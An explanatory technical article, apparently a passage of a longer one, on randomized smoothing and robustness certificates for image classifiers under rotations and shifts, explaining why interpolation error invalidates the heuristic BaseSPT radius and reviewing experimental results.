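# Heuristic, distributional and individual robustness guarantees for smoothed classifiers under image transformations

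## Smoothed classifiers and what a robustness certificate says

Randomized smoothing is a way to prove that small changes to an image cannot alter the label a machine-learning system gives it. The system runs an ordinary neural network on many randomly altered copies of the image and returns the most common label. If one label wins by a wide enough margin, it provably also wins for every image within a certain distance of the original. This guarantee, together with the distance, is called a robustness certificate.

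Researchers first developed randomized smoothing for random noise added to pixels. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, extended it to rotations, shifts and other transformations that move the picture. These transformations introduce an error that invalidates the original argument. The paper's heuristic method ignores this error, its distributional method bounds it for a population of images, and its individual method bounds it for each incoming image.

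### Small changes that alter the answer

An image classifier maps a grid of pixel values to one label from a fixed list. An adversarial example is an image that looks like another one to a person but gets a different label. "Looks like" has no exact definition, so researchers usually use a distance between pixel values instead. Smoothing with pixel noise uses the Euclidean (ℓ2) length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences between the two images. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of length 1 is enough to turn one pixel from black to white, or to move 100 pixels by about 25 of the 255 brightness steps each.

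This measure works poorly for rotations and shifts. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) point out in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* that a slightly rotated image usually looks the same to a person but can be far from the original in pixel distance. If a picture has a sharp edge between black and white running down 100 rows of pixels, shifting it sideways by one pixel turns 100 pixels from one extreme to the other, a change of length 10.

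Such simple transformations can greatly reduce accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to about 10% of the image size, and tested a grid of 31 angles and five shifts along each axis. They counted an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly under every combination. Accuracy fell from 99% to 26% on MNIST (handwritten digits), from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). Even without an attacker, one random rotation and shift from the same range reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 61%.

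Bigger networks with more training data reduce the problem but don't remove it. *Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) found that moving the crop of an image by one pixel could change the predicted class for roughly 7% of images with DINOv2 and 15% with OpenCLIP, two large models that other systems build on. The internal representation was even less stable. When Shifman and Weiss used it to find the most similar picture among 1,300 of the same class, a one-pixel move could change the result for about 38% of images with DINOv2.

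### Surviving attacks and having a proof

One way to defend a classifier is to attack it, fix what fails and attack it again. But withstanding one attack doesn't show that the classifier would withstand others. The CIFAR-10 network of Engstrom and colleagues, for example, kept 63% accuracy against a search that followed the gradient (the direction in which the network's error grows fastest), but only 3% against a grid search over the same range of changes.

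This has happened to published defences too. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences without certificates from the machine-learning conference ICLR that year and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. These seven spoiled the information that attacks follow but left the adversarial examples in place. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) reports that the robustness of defences that inject random noise into a network often comes from obfuscated gradients, and that a popular five-point checklist cannot rule this out.

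Smoothing also injects random noise, so the warning applies to it too. Engstrom and colleagues had tried a majority vote over random rotations and shifts, without proving a guarantee. Under the grid search, the vote raised the standard ImageNet network's accuracy from 31% to 40% but lowered the standard MNIST network's from 26% to 19%. Without a proof, we can't tell how accurate the vote would be under a stronger search.

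A certificate covers a set of changes, and it holds for every change in that set, however an attacker finds it.

### The vote and its radius

Smoothing starts from a base classifier f, the ordinary neural network. To each pixel of an image x it adds an independent random number from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Write ε for the whole pattern of noise. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to return on the noisy image:

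g(x) = the class c with the largest probability P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

Two earlier groups had proved guarantees for this kind of vote, but their radii were smaller than necessary. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the largest radius that the vote alone can support. Suppose that f returns class A on noisy copies of x with probability at least p_A, and returns each other class with probability at most p_B, where p_B is no larger than p_A. Then g returns A on x + δ for every change δ whose Euclidean length is less than

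R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.05) ≈ −1.64.

Suppose σ = 0.5 and the classifier labels 90% of noisy copies "dog" and 5% "wolf", the runner-up. The radius is then 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.64) ≈ 0.73. The smoothed classifier still answers "dog" after any change of length below 0.73, whether the change is spread faintly across the picture or concentrated in one pixel.

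The proof finds the worst possible base classifier f. With only two classes, all we know about f is that it returns A on at least a share p_A of noisy copies of x. Moving the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The f that loses the most votes from this move has a flat decision boundary at right angles to δ, with class A on the side that the cloud is leaving. Cohen and colleagues show this with a version of the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classical result about telling two distributions apart. For this worst f, the share of A after the move is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the length of the change. With p_A = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, a change of length 0.3 lowers the share to about 75%, and the share reaches 50% only at a length of about 0.64. Since the worst f keeps its majority for A up to that length, every other f with the same p_A does too.

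The argument makes no assumption about how the network works inside, so it applies to networks of any size. But a network trained without noisy images will classify noisy copies of an image inconsistently and get a small radius or none, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on images with noise of the same σ.

They also proved that the radius is tight, meaning that for any change longer than R, some base classifier with the same vote shares would give a different answer. The actual network may still keep its answer beyond R. Cohen and colleagues construct a smoothed classifier whose answer is the same everywhere, even though the formula certifies a radius arbitrarily close to zero. In *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) still describe a persistent gap between the robustness that smoothing can certify and the robustness that attacks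 reveal. They narrow it by also using a limit on how fast the base network's output can change.

### Estimating the vote from samples

Nobody can compute the vote shares of a neural network exactly, because there are infinitely many noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues estimate them with a procedure called CERTIFY. It draws 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class, then a fresh batch of 100,000 to estimate that class's share. The second batch has to be fresh because the class that wins a sample tends to have a larger share of that sample than its true share.

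The raw share in the second batch might still be too high by chance, so CERTIFY replaces it with a Clopper-Pearson lower bound. If the class got k votes out of n, the bound is the true share at which k or more votes would occur with probability α, a small number that the user picks. At any lower share, k or more votes would be less likely. The true share is at or above the bound with probability at least 1 − α. CERTIFY then uses the worst case, in which the whole remaining share goes to one runner-up, so p_B = 1 − p_A and the radius simplifies to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). If the lower bound is one half or less, the procedure abstains, returning no class and no radius.

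In the dog example, assigning the remaining 10% of votes to a single runner-up reduces the radius from 0.73 to 0.64. If the 90% comes from 900 votes out of 1,000 and α is 0.001, the Clopper-Pearson lower bound is about 0.87, which reduces the radius further to about 0.56.

Bounding the runner-up's share separately can give a larger radius, even where the winner has less than half of the votes. Delattre and colleagues note that one must then allow for an error in any of the class shares, which on ImageNet means dividing α by 1,000, and that dividing it by only two is wrong. Their solution is to put the weaker classes into a few groups and bound each group's share.

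Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all n noisy copies agree, the lower bound is only α^(1/n). With α = 0.001, the largest possible radius is about 1.5σ for 100 copies and about 3.8σ for 100,000, so using a thousand times as many copies increases it by a factor of only about 2.5.

The confidence 1 − α is over the random noise samples that CERTIFY draws. At α = 0.001, a run of CERTIFY has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of returning a radius within which the smoothed classifier's prediction changes.

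Certifying one ImageNet picture took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. Predicting a class without certifying a radius took 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies. The prediction procedure abstains when the two leading classes are too close to separate, which happened for 12% of ImageNet pictures with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this, because a change slightly shorter than R may bring the vote so near a tie that the procedure usually abstains, even though the same class still leads the exact vote. The certificate rules out a switch to another class but not an abstention, so a user who cannot tolerate abstentions needs a wider margin.

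### Certified accuracy

To compare methods, researchers report certified accuracy at a radius r: the share of test images that the smoothed classifier gets right and for which it also has a certificate of radius at least r. (With sampled votes the figure is approximate, because each certificate may fail with probability α. Cohen and colleagues found the difference negligible for small α.)

On 500 ImageNet pictures, their classifier with σ = 0.25 was right 67% of the time and had a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5. With σ = 1.00 it was right only 44% of the time, and its certified accuracy was 38% at radius 0.5 and 12% at radius 3.0. More noise makes longer changes certifiable, but the classifier then makes more mistakes on unaltered pictures. A one-pixel shift of a sharp edge can produce a change of length 10, far beyond even the 3.0 radius. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025),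 in *Position*, likewise think it unlikely that certificates for pixel distances cover rotations and shifts.

### The known original and the received image

People who ask for a certificate may have either of two questions in mind.

The known-original question is whether an untouched image x keeps its class under every change an attacker is allowed to make to it. A developer with a test set has such untouched images and usually summarizes the answers as certified accuracy.

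The received-image question is whether an image x′ that arrives at a running system has the same class as the original image x. An attacker may have altered the image, and nobody at the receiving end has the original.

For added pixel noise, one certificate settles both. Suppose that the attacker can add any change δ shorter than r, so x′ = x + δ, and that the system certifies x′ with a radius R of at least r. Since the distance between x and x′ is less than r, x lies inside the ball of radius R around x′. The smoothed classifier returns the same class throughout that ball, so x and x′ have the same class even if the exact position of x is unknown. For example, if the attacker's limit is 0.5 and the received picture has a certified radius of 0.56, the original has the same class. If the certified radius is only 0.3, the original may lie outside the ball, so the certificate does not guarantee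 that it has the same class.

The step back from x′ to x works because subtracting δ exactly undoes adding it. Fischer and colleagues point out that this fails for rotations, because rotating the image back does not restore the original pixels.

Neither answer means that the class is correct. If the base classifier takes a certain husky for a wolf on 95% of noisy copies, the smoothed classifier returns "wolf" with a large radius for the original and every slightly altered version. In an extreme example from Cullen and colleagues, a classifier that returns the same class with probability 0.75 for every input is useless but gets a certificate everywhere. They also stress that an attacked image can have a certificate. An attacker who exceeds the assumed limit may move the image far into the wrong class's region, and the certificate then describes the stability of the wrong answer.

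From this they argue that today's certificates may amount to "security theater". That seems too strong when the attacker really is limited as assumed, since they grant that the predicted class then cannot change. But nothing in the received image or its certificate can confirm that limit. The certificate also doesn't show that the prediction is correct. Certified accuracy does account for correctness, because test images come with their true labels, but images that arrive at a running system have no labels.

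## Smoothing over angles and shifts, and why resampled images break the proof

A rotation can change thousands of pixel values, but it has only one parameter, the angle. A change in brightness or volume also has one parameter, and a shift has two. Smoothing can add random noise to these parameters instead of to the pixels, and the certificate then covers a range of angles or shifts.

### A vote over angles

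Write ψ_β(x) for the image x after a transformation with parameter β, such as a rotation by β degrees. Fischer and colleagues define the smoothed classifier in the same way as for pixel noise, except that the random number is now the parameter:

g(x) = the class c with the largest probability P(f(ψ_β(x)) = c), where β ~ N(0, σ²I).

With σ = 30°, the system rotates each copy of the picture by a random angle and labels it with the base classifier. About two thirds of the angles lie between −30° and 30°, and about one in twenty is beyond 60° in either direction. The base classifier therefore has to recognise strongly tilted objects, or no class will get a clear majority. The system estimates the vote shares from samples, as it does for pixel noise.

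Large pixel distances no longer matter when the smoothing is over a transformation's parameters. Li, Weber and colleagues calculate in *Transformation-Specific Smoothing for Robustness Certification* that raising the brightness by 10% moves an ImageNet image a Euclidean distance of about 38.7. That is roughly ten times the largest radius that Cohen and colleagues' procedure can certify with σ = 1 and 100,000 noisy copies. In a vote over random brightness changes, the same increase has a length of only 0.1.

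### The theorem

The guarantee holds for composable transformations. A transformation is composable if applying parameter γ and then β gives exactly the same result as applying β + γ once:

ψ_β(ψ_γ(x)) = ψ_{β+γ}(x) for all β and γ.

Under Theorem 3.2 of Fischer and colleagues, g then returns the winning class A on ψ_γ(x) for every γ whose Euclidean length is less than

r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

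Cohen and colleagues proved the same formula for pixel noise, but here p_A and p_B bound the vote shares over randomly transformed copies of x, and σ and r are in the units of the transformation parameter. If σ = 30°, p_A = 0.90 and p_B = 0.10, the radius is 15° × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 38.4°. If rotations composed exactly, the smoothed classifier would give the same answer for every rotation of x by less than 38.4° in either direction.

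For shifts, the parameter is a pair of numbers, and the radius limits its length. With σ = 1.5 pixels and the same vote shares, the radius is about 1.92 pixels. This covers a shift of one pixel to the right and one down, which has length 1.41, but not a shift of two pixels to the right. Fischer and colleagues also prove a version that allows a different σ for each parameter, so the certified region can be longer in one direction than another.

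### How the proof works

Suppose the attacker rotates the picture by γ = 20°. To classify the result, the system rotates it again by random angles β, so the votes are the labels f(ψ_β(ψ_20(x))). Composition lets us replace the two rotations with one and write each vote as f(ψ_{β+20}(x)). The proof uses composition only in this step.

After this step we only need to think about angles. Each angle z has a fixed label, f(ψ_z(x)), which is the base classifier's answer when the original image is rotated by z in a single step. Both votes sample these labels at angles drawn from a bell curve, which is centred on 0° for the original image and on 20° for the attacked one. This is the same situation as in the proof for pixel noise, with a line of angles in place of the space of all images.

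What remains is to find the labelling that hurts class A most. When the centre of the bell curve moves from 0° to γ, some angles come up more often and others less often. The new frequency of an angle z divided by its old frequency is

exp(γz/σ² − γ²/(2σ²)).

For a positive γ, this ratio rises with z. Class A therefore does worst if it has every angle up to some cut-off and none beyond it, because those angles have the smallest ratios. If class A has 90% of the original vote, the cut-off is 30° × Φ⁻¹(0.90) ≈ 38.4°. After a move of 20°, angles near 0° come up about 0.80 times as often as before, and angles near the cut-off about 1.88 times as often.

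No other labelling with the same vote share is worse for class A. Any other such labelling must give class A some angles beyond the cut-off in place of some below it. The move multiplies the votes beyond the cut-off by more than 1.88 and the votes below it by less, so class A ends up with more votes than it would under this labelling.

With several parameters, the cut-off is a flat boundary and class A has everything on one side of it, which mathematicians call a half-space. (The appendix of Fischer and colleagues prints Φ instead of Φ⁻¹ in the definition of this half-space, but the rest of the calculation uses Φ⁻¹.)

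In the worst case, class A's share after a 20° rotation is Φ((38.4 − 20)/30), or about 73%. The same argument in reverse shows that the runner-up's share is at most 27%. The two bounds meet at 50% at a rotation of 38.4°, which is the theorem's radius. The theorem also reduces the radius when the base classifier has a small chance of giving an arbitrary answer.

For a composable transformation, the theorem also applies when the system receives only the transformed image. Suppose an attacker sends x′ = ψ_γ(x), with γ no larger than 30°, and the system certifies x′ with a radius of 38.4°. The certificate covers the parameter −γ, and ψ_{−γ}(x′) is exactly x. The original therefore has the same class as the received image, even though the system doesn't know γ.

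### Transformations that compose

Volume changes compose, so raising the volume of a recording by 6 decibels and then lowering it by 2 is the same as raising it by 4. Fischer and colleagues measure the change β in decibels and multiply the signal by 10^(β/20), and multiplying powers of ten adds their exponents. This holds for exact numbers, but an audio file with 16 bits per value rounds the result. If a loud passage exceeds the largest value the file can store, saving it cuts off the peaks, and lowering the volume afterwards doesn't bring them back.

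Gaussian blur also composes. It replaces each pixel with an average of its surroundings, weighted by a bell curve. In *TSS*, Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2021) take the squared width of the curve as the parameter and prove that these squares add when one blur follows another. A blur of width 3 followed by one of width 4 equals a single blur of width 5, since 9 + 16 = 25.

The parameter of a blur can't be negative, so Li and colleagues draw it from one-sided distributions instead of the usual Gaussian. This can increase the radius. For example, if 99% of the copies get the winning label and the rest go to one runner-up, their formulas give a radius of about 3.9 standard deviations for exponential noise and 2.3 for Gaussian noise. This comparison assumes that the vote share is the same under both kinds of noise, which may not be true of a real network.

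Blur also shows that a certificate for a received image may not cover the original, even when the transformations compose. No blur can undo another, so Li and colleagues' certificate covers blurrier versions of the received image but not the sharper original.

Whole-pixel shifts need no averaging between pixels, and they compose exactly if pixels that leave on one side come back in on the other. Li and colleagues also treat them as composable if the empty strip at the edge is filled with a mirror image of the nearby pixels, but say that filling it with black would break composition. Mirroring breaks composition at the border too. If a row of five pixels a, b, c, d, e shifts right by one pixel, e leaves the frame, and when the row shifts back, the mirror fills the gap with a copy of another pixel instead of e.

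### Resolvable transformations

The proof can survive without parameters that simply add. Li and colleagues call a transformation resolvable if two applications in a row always equal one application with some other parameter. In symbols, for every first parameter α there is a function m such that

ψ_β(ψ_α(x)) = ψ_{m(β)}(x) for every image x and every second parameter β.

The function m may depend on α but not on the image. It must also be smooth and reversible, so that we can work out the distribution of m(β) from that of β. Composable transformations, which Li and colleagues call additive, are the special case m(β) = α + β.

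Changing brightness and contrast together is resolvable but not additive. The transformation adds a number b to every pixel and then multiplies the result by a contrast factor. Suppose the attacker adds 0.1 and doubles the contrast, and the smoothing then adds another 0.1. The result is 2(x + 0.1) + 0.1 = 2(x + 0.15). A single transformation with the same effect therefore adds 0.15 before doubling, not 0.2, because the second 0.1 was added after the doubling.

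The votes on the original and attacked images still sample the same set of labels, so a guarantee is possible. But the attack now narrows the bell curve for brightness as well as moving it. Li and colleagues account for the narrowing first, then the move. If the contrast is doubled, by their formula a class with 90% of the votes keeps at least 80% after the narrowing. They use this lower share to calculate how far the curve can safely move.

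The certificates are useful in practice. On 500 ImageNet images, Li and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 70.0% for brightness changes of up to 40%, while attacks within that range reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 74.4% to 18.4%. For blurs with a squared width of up to 36, the certified accuracy was 51.6%, and attacks reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 8.2%.

### The pixel grid and bilinear interpolation

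Suppose a picture has a colour at every point of an infinite plane. Two rotations about the same centre then compose exactly into one rotation whose angle is their sum, and shifts add in the same way. When rotations and shifts are combined, their parameters don't simply add, because rotating a picture and then shifting it differs from shifting it and then rotating it. A stored image, however, has values only at the points of a grid, and a rotation rarely moves grid points onto grid points.

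Software therefore works backwards, calculating for each pixel of the new image which point of the old image should land there. This point usually lies between four old pixels, so the software has to estimate its value, which is called interpolation.

Bilinear interpolation takes a weighted average of the four pixels and gives the nearer ones more weight. If the point lies a fraction a of the way from the left column to the right one and a fraction b of the way from the upper row to the lower one, the weights are

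- (1 − a)(1 − b) for the upper left pixel,
- a(1 − b) for the upper right pixel,
- (1 − a)b for the lower left pixel,
- ab for the lower right pixel.

With a = 0.3 and b = 0.2, the weights are 0.56, 0.24, 0.14 and 0.06. If the upper left pixel is white (1) and the other three are black (0), the new pixel is grey, with a value of 0.56. Fischer and colleagues treat points outside the old image as black.

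Resampling averages neighbouring pixels, which tends to blur fine detail. Rotating a picture by 15° twice resamples it twice, while rotating it by 30° resamples it once. Li and colleagues use this example to show that the two results look very similar but are not identical.

Other resampling methods can have the same problem. If the software copies the nearest original pixel instead of averaging, two successive shifts of 0.4 pixels leave the image unchanged, but a single shift of 0.8 pixels moves everything by a whole pixel.

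### The interpolation error

Write T_β for everything that the computer does to the image: it rotates or shifts the picture by β, resamples it and rounds each value to one of the 256 levels that 8 bits can store. Fischer and colleagues define the interpolation error as the pixel difference between transforming twice and transforming once:

ε(β, γ, x) = T_β(T_γ(x)) − T_{β+γ}(x).

For a composable transformation, this difference is zero for every β, γ and x.

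The error appears even in a row of five pixels, such as one white pixel on black, (0, 0, 1, 0, 0). Shifting this row right by half a pixel replaces each pixel with the average of itself and the pixel to its left, which gives (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0). A second half-pixel shift gives (0, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25). But a single whole-pixel shift involves no averaging and gives (0, 0, 0, 1, 0).

The interpolation error is (0, 0, 0.25, −0.5, 0.25), with Euclidean length √(0.0625 + 0.25 + 0.0625) ≈ 0.61. Rounding to 8 bits changes this length by less than 0.001, so nearly all of the error here comes from the averaging.

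In a larger image the errors add up. For a sharp edge between black and white, the same two half-pixel shifts produce an error of about 0.35 in each row. If the edge runs down 100 rows, the whole error vector has length about 3.5. An image of uniform brightness has almost no error away from its borders, so the error depends on the image as well as on the two parameters.

### Where the proof fails

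With T in place of ψ, the votes on the attacked image are f(T_β(T_γ(x))). The proof depends on replacing them with f(T_{β+γ}(x)), which is no longer valid because the two images differ by ε(β, γ, x) and the base classifier may label them differently.

Resampling invalidates the guarantee rather than slightly reducing its radius. The vote on the original image uses copies resampled once, while the vote on the attacked image uses copies resampled twice. These are generally different images, so the labels of one set put no limit on the labels of the other. A base classifier could label every copy in the first vote "dog" and every copy in the second "wolf", so the attack could change the smoothed classifier's answer even when the vote on the original was unanimous.

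Real networks are less extreme, but the failure does occur in them. Fischer and colleagues calculated the theorem's radius for 30 images from each of four datasets, ignoring the interpolation error, and then tried random rotations within that radius. They blacked out everything outside a central circle, because rotation moves the corners of a picture out of the frame. For 10 of the 30 CIFAR-10 images, they found a rotation that broke the supposed guarantee. They then repeated the test with one rotation by β + γ in place of two successive rotations, and found no violations in any of the four datasets. A search over random rotations can't prove that there are no violations, but the result is what we would expect from the theorem when composition holds.

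### Why rotating back does not restore the original

Even a valid certificate for the received image does not prove that the original has the same class. Suppose that x′ = T_γ(x) arrives, and that g provably gives the same answer on x′ and on T_β(x′) for every angle β from −30° to 30°. If the attacker used an angle γ in this range, the certificate covers rotation by −γ, which turns the picture back to its old position. But because rotation resamples the image, the result may not equal x, so the certificate may not cover the original.

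But the certificate covers the image T_{−γ}(T_γ(x)), which differs from x. In the row of five pixels, the attacker's half-pixel shift produces (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0). Shifting this half a pixel back to the left gives (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0). The white pixel is back in the middle, but it has faded to grey and spread to its neighbours.

No other shift of x′ recovers the original (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), because bilinear interpolation only takes averages, and an average of values no larger than 0.5 can't be 1. A proof about every shifted version of x′ therefore doesn't apply to the original, however wide a range of shifts the certificate covers.

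The difference between the rotated-back image and the original is ε(−γ, γ, x), since a rotation by 0° leaves the original unchanged. To calculate it directly, the receiver would need both the angle and the original image, but has neither.

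## The heuristic guarantee: ignoring the interpolation error

The simplest way to deal with the interpolation error is to treat it as zero. Fischer and colleagues call this method BaseSPT, where SPT stands for smoothing with parameterized transformations.

### What BaseSPT does and promises

BaseSPT uses the theorem's smoothed classifier unchanged and applies the random rotations or shifts with ordinary resampling. It then puts the vote shares into the theorem's formula to get a radius in degrees or pixels.

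This radius looks like a certified one, but the theorem requires transformations that compose, and resampled rotations don't. BaseSPT therefore doesn't prove robustness for either a known original or a received image. One NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Fischer and colleagues called the method "a heuristic defense that yields no certificate". A heuristic guarantee here is an expectation that the answer will stay the same, based on a nearly valid argument and tests.

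### Why the vote may hold anyway

The argument is nearly valid because the leading class can lose some votes and still win. Suppose that σ = 30°, a class has 90% of the votes, and the attacker rotates the picture by 20°. If rotations composed exactly, the class would keep at least 73% of the votes. In reality the copies are resampled twice, which may change some of their labels. If 5% of the labels change, the class still has at least 68% of the votes and wins. It could lose only if more than 23% of the labels changed.

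This margin shrinks as the attacker's angle grows. At 35° it is about 5 percentage points, and at the theorem's radius of 38.4° it is zero.

Real networks probably tolerate larger rotations than the theorem guarantees, because the theorem assumes the worst possible pattern of labels. In that pattern, the base classifier is right at every angle up to 38.4° in one direction and at every angle in the other, even upside down. A more typical network recognises an object when it is roughly upright and fails when it tilts too far either way. To get 90% of the votes, such a network has to be right up to about 49° on both sides. After a rotation of 38.4°, the class then still has about 64% of the votes, compared with 50% in the worst case.

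If the interpolation error changes few labels, the smoothed classifier's prediction should usually stay the same. However, BaseSPT does not bound how many labels the error changes.

### Accuracy under attack

Fischer and colleagues tested BaseSPT with the worst-of-k attack, which Engstrom and colleagues introduced. The attack draws k random parameters from the attack range and keeps the one with the highest loss. The loss is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The attack needs only the network's outputs, not its gradients. With k = 1 it applies a single random transformation, and as k grows it approaches a full search.

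Fischer and colleagues used k = 100 and made three attacked copies of each of 1,000 images. The base classifiers were standard networks without any special training, and the ImageNet one was a publicly available, ready-made network. Each vote used 1,000 copies, with σ equal to the attacker's largest possible rotation or shift along an axis. Besides the three datasets already described, they used Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and GTSRB (German traffic signs).

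| Dataset | Attack range | Base classifier, unaltered images | Base classifier, attacked | Smoothed classifier, attacked | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | rotation ±30° | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Fashion-MNIST | rotation ±30° | 0.91 | 0.13 | 0.87 | 7.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | rotation ±30° | 0.91 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| GTSRB | rotation ±30° | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 8.00 |
| ImageNet | rotation ±30° | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 5.43 |
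| MNIST | shift ±4 pixels | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Fashion-MNIST | shift ±4 pixels | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 6.12 |
| CIFAR-10 | shift ±4 pixels | 0.91 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| GTSRB | shift ±4 pixels | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 5.17 |
| ImageNet | shift ±20 pixels | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 6.70 |

For rotations, the vote restored nearly all of the lost accuracy. It did less well against shifts, especially on MNIST, where the smoothed classifier was right only 53% of the time. A likely reason is that the vote shifts each copy by 5 pixels on average, on top of the attacker's shift. An MNIST image is only 28 pixels wide, and the network had no special training on digits so far from the centre.

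Most of the running time goes into making the transformed copies. The network can label all 1,000 of them in one batch.

### How strong the attack was

Trying 100 random angles seems to be a fairly strong attack on the base classifiers. Engstrom and colleagues ran a grid search over rotations up to 30° on their own standard networks and measured accuracies of 71% on MNIST and 25% on CIFAR-10, close to the 73% and 26% in the table. On ImageNet they measured 45%, compared with 56% in the table, though the networks differ.

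However, random search can miss narrow ranges of transformations that fool the network. A hundred random angles between −30° and 30° have less than a 1% chance of missing a given band 3° wide, but about a 19% chance of missing a band 1° wide. This matters because Engstrom and colleagues found that the angles that fool a network don't form one continuous block. Shifts have two parameters, so random samples cover them more thinly. On ImageNet, a hundred random shifts of up to 20 pixels along each axis have about a 37% chance of missing a given patch of 4 by 4 pixels.

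Grid search is feasible because there are few parameters. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) confirms that searching a grid of 775 combined rotations and shifts per image finds the most adversarial examples.

The bigger weakness is that Fischer and colleagues chose the transformations that were worst for the base classifier, not the smoothed one, and then tested the smoothed classifier on the resulting images. Suppose that the base classifier fails only between 12° and 14°. The attack will pick an angle in this band, but the smoothed classifier will rotate nearly all of its copies out of the band before taking the vote. The test therefore shows that voting corrects the base classifier's mistakes, but the smoothed classifier may have weak angles of its own, which the attack wasn't designed to find.

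A stronger test would choose the angle by its effect on the vote. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, recommends that attacks on a randomized defence account for many random draws, so that the adversarial example still works on a new one. It also recommends first running the attack with a single fixed draw. If the attack fails even then, it is probably faulty.

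The choice of attack and vote can matter a great deal. When Engstrom and colleagues put a standard CIFAR-10 network behind a vote in an earlier experiment, its accuracy under their grid search rose only from 3% to 8%, far below the 85% in the table. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because their attacker combined rotations with shifts, and their vote used a small number of copies, with rotations of at most 15°. But the 8% is a good reason not to assume that BaseSPT would keep 85% accuracy against any attacker.

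### Submitting the same image again

A vote over random angles can also give different answers to the same picture. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out that an attacker can exploit this by submitting one image many times. If the vote is right with probability p on each attempt, it is right on all N attempts with probability p^N. With p = 0.99, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one wrong answer.

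Lucas and colleagues remedy this by using the same random draws for every prediction. In their CIFAR-10 tests with pixel noise, the fixed and random versions were equally accurate under a gradient attack when they used about five or more noisy copies of each image. They conclude that the protection comes from combining the classifier's outputs on many nearby inputs, and that unpredictability adds nothing.

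Fixed draws would be a problem for a certified method because the statistical bound on the vote share assumes that the random angles are independent of the image, and an attacker who knows the angles can choose an image based on them. This problem doesn't affect BaseSPT because it has no certificate.

### Testing the supposed radius

Fischer and colleagues also checked whether the theorem's radius holds in practice. They calculated it for 30 images from each dataset, using votes of 2,000 copies. They then applied random rotations or shifts within the radius and counted an image as a violation if at least one of these changed the smoothed classifier's answer.

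| Dataset | Median radius, rotation | Images with violations | Median radius, shift | Images with violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28.34° | 0 of 30 | 1.12 pixels | 0 of 30 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 13.45° | 1 of 30 | 1.78 pixels | 1 of 30 |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.16° | 14 of 30 | 4.76 pixels | 14 of 30 |
| GTSRB | 20.93° | 0 of 30 | 2.58 pixels | 0 of 30 |
| ImageNet | 27.13° | 1 of 30 | 16.43 pixels | 0 of 30 |

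The rotation setting was ±30° for every dataset except ImageNet, where it was ±10°.

On CIFAR-10, nearly half of the radii were wrong, so they cannot serve as certificates. The single violations elsewhere are weaker evidence, because certificates from sampled votes can fail by chance. Fischer and colleagues usually allow a 1% chance of failure per image. At that rate, a set of 30 certificates could include at least one failure up to 26% of the time, even if the transformation composed perfectly.

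The paper tested 100 transformed copies of each image according to its text, but 30 according to the table's caption. This number affects how much we can conclude from the zeros in the table. If 100 random rotations produce no violation, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the angles within the radius would produce one. With 30 rotations, the limit is 9.5%. For the median MNIST radius, the range from −28.34° to 28.34° could therefore still contain about 1.7° of angles that produce violations if 100 rotations were tested, or 5.4° if 30 were.

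### Isolating the cause

Fischer and colleagues ran two further experiments to test whether the interpolation error caused the violations under rotation. In the first, they added the blackening known as a circular vignette, which makes the interpolation error much smaller and brings rotations closer to composing.

With the vignette, the violations fell from 14 to 10 on CIFAR-10 and from one to zero on Fashion-MNIST. MNIST and GTSRB stayed at zero, and ImageNet wasn't part of this experiment. The drop on CIFAR-10 isn't strong evidence for the vignette, because a difference of four images out of 30 could be chance. Fischer and colleagues also retrained the networks on vignetted images, and the median CIFAR-10 radius fell from 19.16° to 11.49°, so the test with the vignette covered smaller rotations.

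The second experiment, the control with a single rotation by β + γ, is much more convincing. It used the same images, and all 10 remaining CIFAR-10 violations disappeared.

Since the control still used sampled votes, sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the 10 violations. The difference between rotating twice and rotating once explains them much better. Fischer and colleagues report no such control for shifts, so the cause of the 14 shift violations is less certain.

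### When a heuristic defence is enough

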